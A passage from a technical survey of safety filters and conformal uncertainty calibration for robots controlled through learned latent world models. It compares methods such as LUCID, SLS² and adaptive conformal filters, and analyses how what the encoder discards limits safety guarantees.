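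In a harder simulated task, a Franka arm tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness vary, and the robot does not know them. Seo and Bajcsy calibrated on 200 trajectories and ran each of two task policies 2,000 times. Without a filter, one policy completed the task in 44% of its runs and failed in 54%. With LUCID, it completed 73% and failed in 19%. With LUCID but without the familiarity condition, it completed none and still failed in 43%, so extreme caution in latent space did not make the robot safe. LUCID also did better than the averaging filter in a version with fixed physics, where the uncertainty came from what the camera could not show and from errors in the model.

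On the real arm with the egg, Seo and Bajcsy changed the friction by putting different tapes on the spatula. They calibrated on 50 trajectories, too few to support a guarantee above about 98%, and replayed 50 recorded trajectories on three surfaces. The failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. They also used the adversary's predictions to choose among eight candidate movements from a task policy, which raised the number of successful runs from 7 to 14 out of 20 (35% to 70%). Twenty runs per method are too few to say how large the gain is.

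The KL guarantee covers the event that the posterior stays within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of the prior throughout a new trajectory exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. It applies only to latent distributions. Like UNISafe's threshold, the calibrated familiarity threshold only limits how often the filter rejects familiar states.

Seo and Bajcsy also prove that the robust value never exceeds the true safety value in latent space. The proof assumes that the latent state contains everything relevant from the past, that the real latent dynamics lie in the set at every state and action, and that training solves the game exactly. Calibration gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over trajectories like the recorded ones. The adversary can also leave the set if the gain is large enough, because the penalties on it are soft. As Seo and Bajcsy say, the adversary cannot produce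 an outcome that the world model has not learned to represent. If a block hanging over the edge of a table has the same latent state as one lying safely on it, no disturbance in latent space will reveal the danger.

### SLS²: a plan with a tube around it

UNISafe and LUCID check actions that another controller proposes. In SLS², Nath and colleagues instead build the uncertainty into the planner. The planner uses their calibrated one-step ellipsoids to construct a tube around each planned path. At step $k$, the tube should contain the true latent state, allowing for all prediction errors up to then.

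Let $\zeta_k$ be the planned latent state and $v_k$ the planned action. Near the plan, the predictor is roughly linear, so a deviation $d_k$ from the planned state develops as

$$d_{k+1} = E_k w_k + A_k d_k + B_k h_k \quad \text{with } \lVert w_k\rVert \le 1 .$$

The matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the derivatives of the predictor, and $E_k w_k$ ranges over the calibrated ellipsoid. The term $h_k$ is a correction to the planned action. The robot can make this correction because it encodes a new image after every step and sees how far it has strayed from the plan.

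The corrections keep the tube narrow. Suppose the latent state is a single number, each prediction can be wrong by 2 units, and the predictor stretches deviations by a factor of 1.1 per step. Without corrections, the tube extends 31.9 units on each side after ten steps. If the corrections leave only 0.6 of each deviation, it extends 5.0. System level synthesis, the control method that gives SLS² its name, finds the plan and the corrections together. It describes the corrections through matrices $\Phi_{k,j}$ that give the effect at step $k$ of the error made at step $j$. The tube is then

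$$\mathcal R_k = \Big\{\zeta_k + \sum_{j<k}\Phi_{k,j}\,w_j \;:\; \lVert w_j\rVert \le 1\Big\}.$$

A similar tube for the actions has to stay within the robot's limits.

Nath and colleagues use a small latent state, with 24 numbers for two of their tasks (half of them recent changes) and 10 for another. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, a 90% ball has a radius of 5.8 standard deviations for 24 numbers and 14.7 for 192, so the smaller state leaves the planner less room for implausible worst cases.

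The planner also requires the tube to stay inside an in-domain region, an ellipsoid that holds 90% of the calibration latent states, so that the plan stays where the uncertainty ellipsoids are meaningful. This test is loose because the region includes its centre, and almost no Gaussian vector in 24 dimensions lies near the centre. The average latent state therefore passes the test, though perhaps no image produces it.

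To avoid obstacles, Nath and colleagues train a classifier $c(z)$ on simulated images, with labels from the simulator's geometry. Positive scores mean that the image shows no violation. They calibrate it on held-out violating images only, with the score $\max\{0, c(z)\}$, which is zero when the classifier recognises the violation. Suppose there are 99 such images and the tolerated error rate is 5%. The threshold $\eta$ is then the 95th smallest score. If the classifier recognises 90 of the images and gives the other nine positive scores, $\eta$ is the fifth smallest of the nine. The planner requires

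$$c(\zeta_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k ,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the amount by which the score can fall inside the tube, estimated from the classifier's slope.

The classifier's guarantee is that a new violating image scores at or below $\eta$ with probability at least 95%, provided it is exchangeable with the violating images in the calibration set. This is the only calibrated quantity in the three systems whose ground truth comes from outside the encoder, because the simulator provides the label for whether the rope touches the obstacle. The 95% is still an average over the violating images that someone chose to render. If most of the engineer's images of a fallen block show it lying on the floor, the threshold may often fail to flag a block that is just tipping over the edge.

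The theorem about the tube does not include the classifier. It states that

$$\mathbb P\big(s_k \in \mathcal R_k \ \text{for all } k \le T\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $s_k$ is the latent state that the encoder computes from the real images, and $T$ is the length of one plan. In the safe-planning experiments, $T$ was 5 or 10 steps and the planner started afresh after each step, so a long task involves many tubes with one guarantee each. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

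- The prediction errors that occur while the planner is in control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.
- The error ellipsoid at the state the robot actually reaches fits inside the one at the planned state. On two of the tasks the covariance matrix was the same everywhere, so this holds automatically.
- The corrections work for every error in the linear approximation. The predictor is a neural network, and the ellipsoids do not cover what the approximation leaves out.

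The calibration data may also overlap with the training data. The main text of *Pixels to Proofs* describes the calibration data as a held-out subset, but the appendix describes them as transitions from the same expert rollouts that trained the models. If the predictor was trained on these transitions, the ellipsoids are probably too small. For the rope task, Nath and colleagues also set the tolerated error rate at 0.4, so the guaranteed probability that the tube contains the latent path is at most 60%.

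The results are much better than that figure. Nath and colleagues ran SLS² on 35 random start-goal pairs per task. In the cube task, a simulated arm must keep its gripper below 9 cm while moving a cube. In the rope task, two arms carry a rope over a bump on the table. The latent filter in the table is Nath and colleagues' own implementation of the reachability method of Nakamura and colleagues.

| Planner | Cube: stayed safe | Cube: reached goal | Rope: stayed safe | Rope: reached goal |
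|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 97% | 100% | 89% |
| Same constraints without tubes | 31% | 86% | 69% | 92% |
| Latent filter | 0% | 89% | 37% | 100% |
| No constraints | 0% | 83% | 54% | 100% |

The comparison with the planner without tubes is the most informative, because both planners use the same encoder, classifier and threshold. The tubes account for most of the difference in safety. In another task, where a two-jointed arm must avoid a range of joint angles, SLS² and the latent filter were both safe and successful in every run. Nath and colleagues attribute the filter's collisions with the rope to a value function that did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. They trained the filter themselves, and it may perform worse than a version trained by its inventors.

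With no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Planning each step of the rope task took 0.65 seconds on a fast graphics card. The training data for that task was recorded at 20 frames per second, so the planner would be about 13 times too slow to act at that rate. A simulator can be paused during planning, but a real block would keep sliding. The hardware experiment with a real rope used the planner without tubes or obstacle constraints, so the evidence for the safety method comes only from simulation.

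### What caution costs

A system can prevent failures by keeping the robot still, so it should be judged on how many tasks it leaves unfinished as well as how many failures it prevents. The table shows both for the runs without and with each system. In the replays, the robot repeated 100 successful human-operated trajectories of the block-sliding task, each under 20 physics settings.

| Experiment | Failed or unsafe | Completed task | Neither failed nor finished |
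|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID, sliding blocks, policy trained by reward | 54% → 19% | 44% → 73% | 2% → 8% |
| LUCID, sliding blocks, policy trained by imitation | 42% → 24% | 55% → 63% | 3% → 13% |
| LUCID, replays of human control | 47% → 11% | 33% → 34% | 20% → 55% |
| SLS², cube | 100% → 6% | 83% → 97% | not applicable |
| SLS², rope | 46% → 0% | 100% → 89% | not applicable |

The two systems count success differently. For LUCID, a failure ends the run, so preventing it can also allow the task to succeed. In the SLS² experiments, a run could break the safety rule and still reach the goal. Without constraints, the rope reached its goal in every run, but often by passing through the obstacle. Avoiding the obstacle kept SLS² from reaching the goal in four of the 35 runs.

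LUCID's trade-off between preventing failures and completing tasks was least favourable in the replays. It prevented about three quarters of the failures, and the number of trajectories that stayed free of failures under all 20 settings rose from 10 to 77. But the completion rate hardly changed, so most of the prevented failures became timeouts. A person would have to finish those tasks, which is a small burden for a block on a table but a serious one for a robot that has stopped halfway across a road.

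UNISafe gives the engineer more direct control over refusals, because the $\alpha$ she chooses limits the share of familiar transitions flagged as unfamiliar. The share of refused actions can be much larger, since the filter also refuses any action after which it finds no way to avoid a flagged transition. LUCID and SLS² lack this control, because their error rates set only the size of the uncertainty set. How many actions a set of a given size rules out depends on the shape of the latent space, as the car experiments show.

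Only the car experiments measure refusals directly, because the grid gives the right answer for every state. On the real table, the engineer would have to carry out some of the refused pushes to find out how many were harmless.

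## When a new policy chooses the actions

The engineer might collect her calibration pushes with a script that moves the arm in random directions, or have a person move it with a joystick. She then lets a planner control the arm. The table, the block and the world model are the same, so the error for a given push from a given position has the same distribution. But the planner chooses other pushes more often, and if the model predicts those less accurately, the old threshold is too small.

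Let $X$ be the latent state and action, $Y$ the outcome, $P$ the distribution of the logged cases, and $Q$ the distribution of cases under the planner. The physics has not changed, so $P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$, but $P_X$ and $Q_X$ differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

### How a search finds the model's errors

A planner picks a push because its predicted outcome is good, but the prediction can be good only because the model is wrong. Suppose the model's errors are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so a 90% interval extends 1.64 mm on each side of the prediction. If the planner compares ten pushes that would really work equally well, it picks the one with the most optimistic error, meaning the error that makes the push look best. The interval for that push contains the true outcome only if none of the ten errors exceeds 1.64 mm in the optimistic direction,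 which has probability $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$. With 100 candidates, the probability is 0.6%. The effect is usually smaller because real candidates differ in quality and the model makes similar errors on similar pushes.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in latent planners. Tian, Wen and Li measured it in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026). They used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones near those and repeats. They ran this search with a released DINO-WM model on Wall, a simulated task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, and carried out the current plan after every iteration. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan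 failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some iteration had solved.

Neither the predicted cost nor the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training state separated failing plans from successful ones better than chance. A ball with a fixed calibrated radius would be the same size around the predictions for both.

Wall was an extreme case because, in its training data, the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, and the search exploited the resulting error. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan failed on only 5% of the problems that the search had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of such problems in seven and at most 8% in the other six. With DINO-WM on Push-T, it failed on none. Replanning also helps, because the robot can recover from a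 bad first plan.

They also propose a repair that takes little compute. A small network infers which actions would connect the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. The repair makes the planner less likely to choose plans that rely on the model's errors, but does not provide a coverage guarantee.

The policy's actions can also depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formalises the case in which a model's training data influence the inputs it is later used on. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that existing methods can give valid sets for the actions of a fixed policy, but that using those sets to select the policy voids the guarantee. A planner that avoids large uncertainty sets, as SLS²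 does, therefore loses the guarantee unless its errors happen to stay exchangeable with the calibration errors.

### Reweighting the logged pushes

If the engineer knows how the new policy differs from the old one, she can give more weight to the calibration pushes that the new policy would make more often. This is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Mittal and Gupta work out which weights a change of policy requires:

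$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_t(s)}{d_b(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} .$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the log, $\pi_t$ is the new policy, and $d_b(s)$ and $d_t(s)$ are the frequencies of state $s$ under each. The physics is the same under both policies, so it cancels and the outcome does not appear in the formula. The engineer can therefore compute the weight before the push.

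The threshold is a weighted quantile, the smallest value with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the weight of each calibration error and the weight of the new push, whose error counts as infinite.

Suppose the log contains 80 gentle pushes and 20 hard ones, and the model's error is larger on every hard push than on any gentle one. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 91st smallest error, which is the 11th smallest among the hard pushes. It covers every gentle push but only 11 in 21 hard ones on average. If the planner pushes hard 80% of the time, coverage falls to 62%. The correct weights are 0.25 for a gentle push and 4 for a hard one. For a new hard push, the total weight is $20 + 80 + 4 = 104$, and 90% of that is 93.6. The gentle pushes contribute 20 and each hard push contributes 4, so the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 hard errors, and coverage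 under the planner rises to about 92%.

In practice the engineer has only an estimate $\hat w$. Mittal and Gupta prove that, if she fits it on data independent of the calibration cases,

$$\mathbb P_Q\big(Y \in C_{\hat w}(X)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \mathrm{TV}(Q, \hat Q).$$

$\hat Q$ is the distribution for which $\hat w$ would be the correct weight. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The proof starts from the fact that calibration with $\hat w$ gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under $\hat Q$. For any fixed calibration data, "the outcome lies in the set" is a single event, so replacing $\hat Q$ with $Q$ lowers its probability by at most the TV between them.

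A classifier can supply the estimate. The engineer trains it to distinguish logged state–action pairs from pairs that the new policy would produce, which doesn't require observing the outcomes of the new pushes. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a pair that the classifier assigns to the new policy with probability $h$ gets the weight $h/(1-h)$. For a hard push, $h$ is 0.8, so the weight is again 4.

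Mittal and Gupta used the released DINO-WM model and the 192 transitions from 15 Franka episodes described earlier. They ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved and rescaled the ranks to a number $g$ between −1 and 1. This number had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's latent error, so larger movements were harder to predict. They then drew calibration cases with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda g}$, which favours small movements, and test cases with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda g}$, which favours large ones. They did 50 runs, each with 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. The table gives coverage for a 90% target.

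| Shift $\lambda$ | No weights | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, capped at 5 | Effective calibration cases | Radius, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 | 1.27 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 | 1.28 |

At the strongest shift, the unweighted radius was only 0.94 because the calibration draws were mostly small, predictable movements. The correct radius was about a third larger.

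The effective number of cases, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, falls because a few heavily weighted transitions determine the threshold. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the weights range from 0.05 to 20, so 500 draws are equivalent to about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective number to 125 but changes the distribution for which the calibration is valid. The total variation distance rises from 0.9% to 18.7%, and coverage drops to 83.8%.

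The experiment shows that the correction works when the ratio is easy to learn. Mittal and Gupta resampled a small pool of transitions instead of running a second policy, so the same transitions appeared in calibration and testing. Their classifier received the one feature that defined the shift, and the logarithm of the true ratio was exactly linear in that feature. For a real planner, the classifier would have to compare camera images and seven-dimensional arm movements.

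They could also compute the total variation distance exactly, because they had designed both distributions. An engineer without that knowledge has to fall back on a bound from the classifier's excess loss $\Delta$, the amount by which its average log loss exceeds the best possible one:

$$\mathbb P_Q\big(Y \in C_{\hat w}(X)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{\rho\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{2}} .$$

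Here $\rho$ is the share of new-policy pairs in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's probabilities must stay between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. At the strongest shift, this bound guaranteed only 66.5% coverage, but the measured coverage was 90.9%.

The method requires the log to contain every kind of push the planner may choose. Weighting cannot correct for a push harder than any in the log. If a planner always returns one exact push from a continuous range, it has no finite density ratio to a random script. A long search often finds plans of this kind.

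The guarantee also covers only one step. From the second push on, the planner's earlier choices affect where the block starts, so the state factor $d_t/d_b$ matters. The resampling did not test drift in the visited states. Over a whole path, the action ratios multiply, so a ratio of 4 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a trillion.

The method does not correct for a change in the physics. If someone waxes the table, the same push from the same position sends the block further. The weights depend only on the state and the action, so they do not change, and the sets may miss the true outcome on every push.

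### Limiting how far the policy moves

The engineer can also restrict the new policy instead of correcting for any policy. Prinster and colleagues start from a safe policy with recorded outcomes and cap the ratio between the new policy's action probabilities and the safe policy's. With a cap of 2, if the safe policy pushes hard 20% of the time, the new one could push hard at most 40% of the time. The method starts with a cautious cap and relaxes it only as long as the estimated risk plus a safety correction stays within the tolerance for every cap tried so far. It bounds the expected loss, which could be the probability that the block falls, so the engineer would not need a latent set. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and biomolecular design, but not on robots, and they assume that the environment stays the same.

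*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with a car whose driving changes how pedestrians walk. The size of the uncertainty set affects the plan, and the plan affects the behaviour that determines the size of the set. The planner therefore works in episodes. It runs the current policy, calibrates a radius on the new data, and adds a margin before switching to the next policy. The margin grows with the difference between the two policies' actions, multiplied by a constant that bounds how sensitive the trajectories are to the actions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly assumes that the score can rise by at most a known amount when the policy changes.

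Such a constant is hard to find for the block. Near the edge of the table, a slightly harder push can make the block fall, so a valid constant would be very large and the margin would rule out most pushes.

### Adjusting the set while the robot works

The episodic planner updates its radius only between episodes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error rate behind the threshold after every single outcome. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. The set at step $t$ uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past scores, and

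$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it a little. For any sequence of data whatsoever,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof uses no probability theory. When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains everything, so the next step cannot be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. When $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next step must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Therefore $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The sum of all the updates, $\gamma\sum(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$, is the total change in $\alpha_t$, so it is also bounded. Dividing by $\gamma T$ bounds the difference between $\alpha$ and the average miss rate.

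This guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so the next set may be far too small. The useless procedure described earlier, which returns either every outcome or none, also has the right long-run average. As with marginal coverage, the misses can all occur at the table's edge. The engineer needs a probability for the next push given everything that has happened so far.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage at particular times only by adding the assumption that coverage varies smoothly with the level $\alpha_t$. Guaranteeing long-run coverage can even make the next set worse, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* for independent data from one distribution. On such data, the coverage of split conformal prediction gets steadily closer to the target, and its next-step errors add up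 to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. The adaptive rule with a fixed step size moves its threshold after every outcome, so its coverage keeps oscillating. Gui and colleagues prove that if a method's long-run rate must stay within order $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence, its next-step errors add up to order $T^{\max\{1/2,\beta\}}$ at best. For $\beta \le 1/2$, this requirement does not raise the order of the total error above $\sqrt T$. The fixed-step rule has $\beta = 1$, where the average error per step need not shrink.

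### A safety filter that learns from its errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the adaptive rule in a latent safety filter of the kind that Nakamura and colleagues introduced. After each step, the robot encodes the new image and measures the distance $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$ from the predicted latent state. The next prediction then gets a ball with radius

$$\min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max}),$$

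where $q_{t+1}$ is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the errors observed so far. The filter searches the ball for the lowest safety value and lets the safety policy take over if that value is at or below a threshold. It starts with the full radius $q_{\max}$ and tightens the ball as small errors accumulate.

The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search away from latent states that no real scene would produce. It also breaks the proof of Gibbs and Candès, because the ball can no longer grow until it contains everything. Cao and Bansal therefore calibrate the cap on recorded trajectories. They take the $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{traj}}$ quantile of the errors in each trajectory, and then the $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{cal}}$ quantile of these values. For a new trajectory exchangeable with the recorded ones, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{cal}}$, the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds the radius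 is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\mathrm{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With the settings of their real-robot experiment ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and the other two rates at 0.25), the last term is $17/T$. At 15 steps per second, a ten-second run has 150 steps, so the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the ball misses on at most 56% of them, which gives little assurance about any one movement.

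The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. In the first, a simulated car enters a slippery zone that multiplies its speed by 1.5, an effect absent from the training data. In the illustrated run, UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision, and across the map it was no higher inside the zone than outside. ACoFi, a filter that adapts its safety threshold to inconsistencies in the value function, did not react in time either. The latent prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered away from the obstacle.

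In the second, a simulated Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal either changed the model's assumed time step or delayed its images. Their filter then succeeded most often and failed far less often than ACoFi and the filter of Nakamura and colleagues. UNISafe failed least often but frequently stalled because it treated the unfamiliar states as unsafe.

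Cao and Bansal tested their filter and three others on a real Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each filter in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe still rescued many throws, while the other two rescued hardly any. With only 20 recordings of each kind per condition, small differences between filters mean little, and a replayed recording does not react to the filter's interventions as a live policy would. The search through the ball raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for this robot.

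Unlike the weights of Mittal and Gupta, this filter can respond to a change in the physics, but only after the change has produced errors. Suppose that after 100 ordinary movements, with $\alpha_t$ at 0.2, the block reaches a waxed patch where every error is much larger. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04. The quantile remains among the ordinary errors until the fourth miss, so the first four balls on the patch are too small. At 15 steps per second, that takes about a quarter of a second, which may be too long for a block at the edge. If the new errors exceed $q_{\max}$, the ball stays too small no matter how many misses occur.

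Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee, and that the exchangeability behind the theorem can fail when the filter takes recovery actions that are missing from the calibration trajectories. This is the same problem the planner has, except that the filter is now the new policy. If the robot's first push on a newly waxed patch sends the block over the edge, both methods fail, because the weights have not changed and the filter has no large error to learn from until the block has fallen.

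## What the encoder discards and how it limits safety claims

Cao and Bansal's filter can react to a waxed patch because the block slides further than the model predicted, so the next latent state differs from the prediction. If a change in the scene doesn't affect the latent state, the filter has no prediction error to react to.

### Scenes that share a latent state

Suppose the robot's table has a removable leaf along one side. The leaf was in place in every training recording, so the encoder did not learn to represent it, and the latent state records only where the block appears in the overhead image. Someone then removes the leaf, leaving the block 20 mm from the edge of the fixed part, and the robot evaluates a push that would move the block 30 mm toward that edge. The block would stay on the table with the leaf in place and fall without it, but the two scenes have the same latent state.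 From above, the fallen block looks slightly smaller but appears in about the same place, so if the encoder also ignores the difference in size, the latent states remain equal after the push.

The fiber of a latent state $z$ is the set of all physical states that lead to it:

$$E^{-1}(z) = \{\, x : E(x) = z \,\}.$$

Here $x$ is the complete physical state, including the leaf, and $E$ is the camera and encoder together. A fiber is a set of physical states, whereas the pre-image of a latent set, described earlier, is a set of images. Different states can share a fiber because the camera didn't record the difference between them or because the encoder discarded it.

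Prediction sets, ensemble scores, safety values and classifier outputs are all functions of the latent state and the action, so they are identical for two scenes that share both. Calibration doesn't change this, since it only selects a threshold. The set around the predicted latent state contains the true next latent state whether the block stays on the table or falls, so the engineer can't determine from even perfect coverage whether the block will fall. She could measure the block's real position during calibration and make a coverage claim about that position. But the set she computes from the latent state would still be the same in both scenes, and its misses could all occur on the rare days when the leaf is missing.

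Memory sometimes helps. A single image doesn't show speed, so a resting block and a sliding block can have the same latent state. The sliding block has moved in the next image, so a monitor that compares successive latent states can tell the scenes apart. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) calls two starting states indistinguishable if they produce the same latent states, and therefore the same actions, at every later time. The tables with and without the leaf are indistinguishable, so a record of the whole past doesn't help.

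Even if a robot succeeds at its task, its encoder may have discarded information that matters for safety. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the robot needs to choose between safe actions.

### A margin for the model's error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, ask when a guarantee proved for a latent model carries over to the real system. They begin with the set $\mathcal S_x$ of safe physical states and derive from it a set of safe latent states,

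$$\mathcal S_z = \big(E(\mathcal S_x^c)\big)^c ,$$

where the superscript $c$ means "everything outside". A latent state belongs to $\mathcal S_z$ only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. Safe states that share a fiber with an unsafe one therefore lose their approval. In the example, every latent state with the block in the leaf's area counts as unsafe, even while the leaf is in place.

The controller then uses a barrier function $\phi(z)$, which is positive well inside the safe set. It chooses actions so that, according to the latent model, $\phi$ never falls faster than the rate $\alpha\phi$. This limit shrinks as $\phi$ approaches zero, so $\phi$ never becomes negative in the model.

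The real latent state moves somewhat differently from the model's prediction. If $F(x)$ is the real rate of change of the physical state under the controller $\pi$, and $f_z$ is the latent model, the model error is

$$\gamma = \sup_x \big\lVert \partial E(x)\,F(x) - f_z\big(E(x), \pi(E(x))\big) \big\rVert .$$

The term $\partial E(x)F(x)$ is the real velocity of the latent state. If $\phi$ changes by at most $L$ per latent unit, then along the real motion

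$$\frac{d}{dt}\phi(E(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\phi(E(x)) - L\gamma .$$

When $\phi$ falls to $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right side is zero, so $\phi$ cannot fall further. The real system stays safe if every latent state with $\phi \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$ lies in $\mathcal S_z$.

Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this on two simulated vehicles, one steered and one moving at constant velocity, which must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder reduces the six numbers that describe the scene to three: the relative position and the steered vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance can add a speed of up to 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $L = 1$ the margin is 0.5, so they place the barrier at a distance of 5. In the simulation, the vehicles stay at least 4.5 units apart even though the disturbance always pushes them together.

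Lutkus and colleagues designed this encoder by hand to preserve the distance between the vehicles, which is the quantity that safety depends on, so all states on a fiber have the same distance. A learned encoder is not guaranteed to preserve it. The error $\gamma$ is also a worst case over all states, which a conformal quantile does not provide. They leave control from camera images and a probabilistic version based on conformal prediction to future work.

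### A perfect latent model and an invisible failure

Mootz and colleagues study what happens when safety does vary within a fiber. Their example has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an action $u$:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1 .$$

The dots mean rates of change. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so the fiber over $z$ contains every state with $x_1 = z$. When $c = 0$, $x_2$ never influences $x_1$, so the latent model $\dot z = u$ is exact and $\gamma = 0$.

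True safety is $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$, where $\ell > 0$ and negative $h$ means failure. The latent barrier is $\phi(z) = 1 - z$. For example, $x_1$ could be a position and $x_2$ a temperature that the camera doesn't record.

Suppose $a = -1$, so that $x_2$ grows by itself, and let $\ell = 0.5$. The controller does nothing, and $x_1$ stays at 0. If $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays there and $h$ is always 1. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1, it grows as $0.1e^t$, so $h$ reaches zero after three units of time and then falls without limit. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, so the barrier computed from it is always 1. As with the constant encoder, a conformal set calibrated on this latent model has radius zero and perfect coverage, but this encoder records a real variable that responds correctly to the robot's actions.

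Mootz and colleagues call a function $\phi$ a certificate if it never overstates safety, so that $\phi(E(x)) \le h(x)$ for every state the system can reach. No certificate exists here, because any function of $z$ has the same single value throughout both runs, while on one of them $h$ falls below any fixed number. The two runs also have identical histories of latent states and actions, so no monitor that uses only those histories can detect the failure, even if it stores them in full.

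This impossibility needs a hidden variable that leaves no trace in the latent state, grows by itself, and lowers safety without limit. In this system, removing any of these properties changes the result:

- If $a > 0$, the hidden variable shrinks towards a steady value. As long as $x_1$ is bounded, $x_2$ stays within a band, and a certificate can allow for the worst value in it.
- If $c \neq 0$, the hidden variable affects how $z$ moves, so a monitor can compute $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$. With $c = 0.01$, this multiplies any error in measuring $\dot z$ by 100.
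- If safety depends on $\ell\tanh(x_2)$ instead of $\ell x_2$, the hidden variable can lower it by at most $\ell$. The function $1 - z - \ell$ then never overstates safety.

The example is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every fiber contains an unsafe state, so $\mathcal S_z$ is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

### The fiber defect

Between a harmless fiber and a hopeless one, a certificate can still be useful with a margin. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state $x_z$ on each fiber and define the fiber defect as the largest amount by which true safety can fall below its value at the reference:

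$$D(z) = \sup_{x \in E^{-1}(z)\,\cap\, R} \big(h(x_z) - h(x)\big).$$

$R$ is the set of states that the system can reach. The defect has the units of $h$, so if $h$ is the block's distance from the table's edge and the missing leaf is 200 mm wide, the defect is 200 mm when the reference has the leaf in place. A latent prediction error has no such direct physical meaning.

The transfer result assumes a barrier that satisfies the conditions of Lutkus and colleagues, that does not overstate safety at the reference states ($\phi(z) \le h(x_z)$), and a largest defect $\bar D$ that is finite. With $\sigma = L\gamma/\alpha$,

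$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -(\sigma + \bar D).$$

The proof combines two bounds. The true state lies on the fiber over $z(t)$, so its safety is at least $h(x_z) - D(z)$, which is at least $\phi(z) - D(z)$. By the earlier result, $\phi$ stays at or above $-\sigma$.

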